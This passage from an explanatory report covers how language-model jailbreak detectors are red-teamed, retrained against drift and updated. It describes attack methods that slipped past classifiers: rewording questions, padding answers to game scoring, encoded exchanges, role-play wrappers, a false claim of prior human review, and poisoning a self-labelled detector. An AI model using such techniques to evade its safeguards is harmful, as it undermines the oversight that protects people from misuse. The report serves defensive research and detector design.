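A check that uses different evidence is more plausibly a separate layer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it responds. At a 1% false-positive rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. Self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's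 other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it is a separate layer. Because it runs after the response, it helps more with monitoring than with blocking the first harmful answer.

### The red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented human test of a detector of this kind is Anthropic's red-teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025. Separate prompt and response classifiers, both made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether anyone could find a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

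The company recruited participants through HackerOne, a platform that pays people to find security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate combines usage logs with self-reported hours, which may make it too high.

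Participants had to get the system to answer ten set questions. They knew its architecture and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers they got. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. A language model scored each answer for detail, using a list of the important facts for that question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average answer from a model without safety training.

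None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

The most successful participants often exploited the scoring instead of defeating the classifiers. Some reworded the questions until they seemed innocent, while others got the model to write answers so long that they contained enough of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since participants answered the hardest in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

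A programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged the text, which made one report at first seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed this error, which is a good reason to test the complete system.

The system that the human participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector could work at an acceptable false-positive rate. The paper's better-known figures belong to a later system, which used smaller classifiers and a set of rules for chemical weapons. That system refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated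 test, compared with 14% without classifiers, but the human participants never attacked it.

The collected attacks also show why prompts written to attack one system can give misleading results when reused to test another. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the participants' prompts against several versions of the model. Only about 16% succeeded even on the version without safety training, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to avoid the classifiers. The success rate fell to 14% with safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. Anyone who used these prompts to test another defence would find that about 84% of them failed even without it.

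Access and automation can make such tests more demanding. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reports that US and British government testers were more effective when they had deeper access to its systems. In October 2026, the company reported that an automated system had outperformed human participants in 23 of 24 safety tests and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. An operator with a similar tool could run adaptive attacks on the complete detector at several thresholds, and so compare designs at the same false-positive rate.

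## Updating the detector as attacks change

A detector can get worse without anyone altering it, because the prompts it receives change. Attackers share new jailbreaks, developers train their models against the old ones, and ordinary users find new things to ask for. Researchers call this drift.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

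The benign prompts came from real chatbot conversations, but the researchers had to reconstruct most of the jailbreak traffic. They used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. For each day they drew ten templates, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and paired each with a different harmful request. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks from only 76 templates, so the average template appears about 40 times. The researchers assumed that votes changed at a constant rate between archived copies, which may make the drift look smoother than it is in real traffic. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums, and the researchers checked them by hand.

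### Retraining on the detector's own labels

People could label every week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tested a cheaper method called self-labelling, in which people label only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labels the new prompts, and the researchers treat those labels as correct and train the next detector on all the data so far.

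| | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter limit, self-labelling cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as full human labelling.

Training each new detector on the previous one's labels works because each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous week's. Suppose someone rewrites a few sentences of a known template, and the detector still catches 95 of 100 prompts that use the new version. The next detector trains on those 95 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, and learns to recognise the new sentences. When someone later rewrites other sentences, it can label most of those prompts correctly too.

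Self-training fails when a new kind of attack appears. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from its training data. It flagged 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If 100 GCG prompts arrived in one week, about 88 would enter the training data labeled as benign, and the next detector would learn to let them through.

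Self-labelling also needs a good first detector. When people labelled only one week of data instead of a month, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. With monthly self-labelled retraining, the detector caught 95.6%, about the same as the 95.5% for one that was never retrained. Retraining on only the least confidently labelled half of the prompts didn't improve detection either, probably because the detector mislabels those prompts most often.

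The high share of jailbreaks in this dataset also helps self-labelling. About one prompt in six is a jailbreak, so at a 0.1% false-positive rate the detector would correctly label almost 3,900 prompts as jailbreaks and wrongly label about 20 benign ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a million prompts would produce 997 correct jailbreak labels and 999 wrong ones. An operator who sees so few attacks should have people check the prompts labelled as jailbreaks before training on them.

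Attackers could also poison the training data deliberately. Their prompts become training examples, and any that the detector passes are labelled benign. By sending many prompts that pass, attackers could gradually widen what the detector accepts. Piet and colleagues' experiment does not test this, because they assume that attackers do not know about the detector. Their statement that self-training "does not lead to model poisoning" refers to the detector's own errors, which did not build up over the ten months. An operator can reduce the risk of deliberate poisoning by limiting how many training examples come from one account and by testing every new detector on a fixed set of human-labelled prompts.

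### Keeping the disguise and changing the request

To find new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a second system, the active monitor. Its transformation replaces the request but keeps the disguise, which SRD-GUARD tries to remove before scoring the request.

The monitor examines a prompt only if the model's response to it was harmful. A language model then separates the wrapper, such as a role-play, from the request inside it, and does so correctly 95% of the time. The monitor has ten known harmful requests, each concerning a different type of harm, that Mistral 7B, a small open model, normally refuses. The monitor puts each request into the wrapper and sends the result to Mistral. A moderation service labels the responses by type of harm, and the monitor flags the original prompt if the labels include at least five different types.

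Counting types of harm, and not just harmful responses, prevents a common false positive. Suppose the original prompt is a long, violent story, and Mistral ignores the inserted requests and continues the story ten times. All ten responses are violent, but they count as one type of harm, so the monitor does not flag the prompt. A wrapper that defeats the model's safety training might instead produce eight harmful responses of eight different types.

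At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts, because its first step excludes those that drew no harmful response. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, so the monitor is worse on familiar attacks, but it did much better than the detector on the two unfamiliar ones. The table covers the attacks that drew a harmful response.

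| Attack | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

The monitor missed the rest mainly because the language model had trouble separating wrapper from request when part of the text was nonsense.

The monitor has other limitations. It can miss a jailbreak written for one request, because the wrapper doesn't work with the other ten. It would also miss a wrapper that works on the protected model but not on Mistral. And because the monitor starts only after the model has produced a harmful response, it can't keep that response from the user unless the operator holds it back while the monitor tests up to ten more requests.

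When Piet and colleagues had the monitor recheck everything the self-trained detector had passed, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The monitor is more useful for showing analysts new techniques. Analysts would still have to review what it flags before using it for training, because only about 8% of those flags would be correct if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak.

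### Training on variants of a few examples

When analysts first find a new attack, they may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a detector can learn from so few. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model summarise the strategy, then write new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. They retrained Llama Guard 2 on up to 1,000 of these variants per strategy, plus benign prompts, and then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate it had before.

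Averaged over three protected models, this reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. The factor was more than 15 for modified versions of the strategies. For example, the guard trained on a Caesar cipher and numeric character codes, and the modified cipher strategy used Morse code.

When the researchers repeated the single example until the training set was equally large, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the original and modified versions. With the variants, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than writing more of them.

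Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that match the observed attacks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of unmodified attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they did considerably worse on modified ones. A pattern could therefore protect a service for the hours or days it takes to retrain the guard, as long as the operator checks it for false alarms.

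Retraining the guard barely increased refusals of benign prompts, but these results are probably too favourable. The benign test prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied benign training examples, and the researchers had filtered out inappropriate content. Requests that look harmful but are legitimate would be a harder test. The modified attacks were also all variations on strategies the guard had seen, so the factor of 15 does not apply to an entirely new strategy.

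The method depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that the method may not be enough where a single harmful response could do great damage. It suits cases where misuse takes many exchanges, which leaves time to respond before much harm is done. Attackers who know how the variants are made might also design attacks that the variants don't cover.

### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

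Developers can also generate new attacks before anyone uses them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard in rounds against an automated attacker that keeps adding strategies to its list. In each round, the attacker disguises harmful and benign prompts, trying several disguises until the current guard mislabels one or the attempts run out. The guard then trains on the disguised prompt and the original, both with the correct label:

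loss = L(disguised prompt) + L(original prompt),

where L measures how far the guard's prediction is from the label. The first term corrects errors on disguised text, and the second keeps the guard accurate on plain text.

The final guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. Qi and colleagues trained other versions with the same amount of data to find out what the changing attacks contributed.

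| Attacks used in training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---:|
| A fixed set, made in advance with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| A growing list, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| A growing list, with feedback from the current guard | 95.0% |

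With a fixed list of 200 strategies, aiming new attacks at the current guard added 2.9 percentage points. Letting the list evolve in response to the guard added another 2.5.

Qi and colleagues also tested their guards on attack families held out of training. These attacks' success rate fell from 54% to 26% as the attacker's list grew from 50 to 200 strategies, but only to 49% when the list stayed at 50. Later guards also resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guards did. About a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still got past the final guard, and an outside team might have found stronger ones.

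The guard let through nearly all prompts in six ordinary benign sets, but it flagged 20% of JailbreakBench's benign requests, which resemble harmful ones. The language-model judges that Li and colleagues tested flagged fewer of these requests, between 9% and 17%. A version of the guard trained without disguised benign examples flagged 41%, and one trained without any benign prompts flagged 75%. Both versions caught more harmful prompts than the final guard, so a team that looked only at detection would have chosen a version with many more false alarms.

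### Finding new misuse in deployment

An operator still has to discover which attacks people are using. One method is Claude's self-assessment, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. Zhang and colleagues explain that after each response, Claude receives a short instruction to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

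This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. Only the instruction and a few words of output are new. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation from the start.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. The test's 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the urgency scores to decide what to read first. The record of refusals also helps, because a harmful request that Claude answered is more urgent for the team updating the detector than one it refused.

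Self-assessment is suited to finding new attacks because it doesn't depend on a list of known ones. Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. However, the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker tried to mislead, so a prompt that convinces Claude that a harmful request is legitimate may also convince it to rate the conversation as harmless. A separate monitor and reports from outside testers can catch some of these cases.

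### The emergency repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to change its detectors within weeks of releasing Claude Fable 5. The model came out on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting technique that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

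The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worth the extra false alarms. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told, so a developer whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

Some of the false alarms are deliberate, because Anthropic sets these classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin". An attack that gets only slightly past the classifier then reaches requests within this margin rather than the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. But its later description of the safeguards lists secure coding and debugging among the uses the classifiers are not meant to block.

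The reported technique seems to have helped attackers little. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The repair thus closed a minor gap and somewhat inconvenienced many developers. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. In tests by Peng and colleagues, retraining worked much better on observed strategies than on modified ones, so the new classifier may be weaker against variations of that technique.

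An emergency update is often too broad at first, so the operator should plan to narrow it. Anthropic said it would refine the new classifier to reduce false positives. It has since also worked on Fable 5's biology safeguards, and wants to give more researchers access through better classifiers and a programme for trusted users.

### Collecting and labelling new cases

Updating the detector should start with a steady supply of examples. The detector's flags mostly show attacks it already catches, so the operator also needs reports from users and paid testers, flags from a separate monitor, and complaints about wrongful blocks. The operator will find few attacks by reading random prompts that the detector passed. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the detector misses 10% of attacks, a random sample of 1,000 passed prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing any. The sample is still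 useful for collecting current benign prompts.

Reviewers should record each attack's disguise, its underlying request and whether the model complied. They also need a way to decide which attacks to address first. Anthropic's draft scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If a jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, its initial rating is 0 regardless of the other criteria. Reviewers may raise the initial rating but not lower it.

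The rating depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when supposedly no tool could find the flaw, but it rates 0 now that every security scanner detects it. A company protecting a customer-service chatbot would need different criteria, such as whether an attack exposes other customers' data.

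### Choosing what to change

The log of versions and scores usually shows which part of the detector failed. Reviewers can write out the request in plain words, score it with the guard and compare the result with the logged scores.

| What reviewers find | What to change first |
|---|---|
| The plain request scores high, but no version exposed it | Transformation |
| A version exposed the request, but the guard gave it a low score | Classifier |
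| One version scored high, but the combined score was low | Aggregation rule |
| Missed attacks score just below the threshold, and few benign prompts do | Threshold |
| The text never reached the detector | The surrounding application |

Suppose an attack uses an unfamiliar encoding. The guard scores the encoded text at 0.10 and the plain request at 0.95, and the threshold is 0.70. Adding a decoder would raise the attack's score well above the threshold, while lowering the threshold to 0.10 would flag a large share of benign prompts. If the detector had already decoded the text and the guard had scored the result at 0.20, a second decoder would not help, and the guard would need training on such requests.

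Some attacks expose a weakness in the whole design. Anthropic describes two attacks that government testers found. In the first, testers got content past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The second was a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in ways the detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one encoding would not have stopped others.

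### Testing and releasing the change

The updated detector has to catch the new attack and still catch the old ones. Before retraining, the operator should set aside some of the new examples for testing. If a language model writes variants of these examples, all variants of one example should go in the same set, either training or test. The operator should also test the updated detector on attacks from earlier updates and record the results separately for each attack family. An update that raises detection of a rare new attack from 20% to 95% may be worse overall if detection of a common one falls from 98% to 90%.

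Next, the operator uses recent benign prompts to reset the threshold, even if only a transformation has changed, and compares the old and new detectors at the same false-positive rate. The benign test should include prompts that resemble the new attack. After the Fable 5 repair, for instance, these would have been ordinary coding and debugging requests.

The new detector can then score real prompts alongside the old one, while the system still acts only on the old one's results. Reviewers only have to read the cases where the two disagree. If each flags 1,000 prompts and they share 900, reviewers read 200. Suppose 80 of the 100 prompts that only the new detector flagged are benign, compared with 30 of the 100 that only the old one flagged. The update would then add 50 false alarms and catch 50 fewer attacks in this traffic, so it should not go live unless the attacks it newly catches are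 much more serious than those it misses.

A staged release limits the damage from errors that this comparison misses, such as a fault in the code that blocks prompts. But a small first stage reveals only large problems. If a service receives a million prompts a day and sends 1% of them to the new detector, it should see about 10 false alarms a day at the intended rate of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.15%, it would see about 15, but 15 or more would also occur on about 8% of days at the intended rate. With 10% of the traffic, the expected counts would be 100 and 150, and the difference would be clear within a day.

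A severe attack may not leave time for every stage. For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its May 2025 safeguards report already listed rapid response as part of the plan, alongside real-time classifiers and offline monitoring. An operator who shortens testing in an emergency should run the remaining tests afterwards and set a date to review the change.

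The operator also needs to store the classifier, the transformations, the rewriter's instructions, the aggregation rule and the threshold together, so that it can return to the previous detector if an update fails. The previous detector will again miss the reported attack that the update was made to catch, so a narrow text pattern matching that attack can stay in place until a corrected version is ready.
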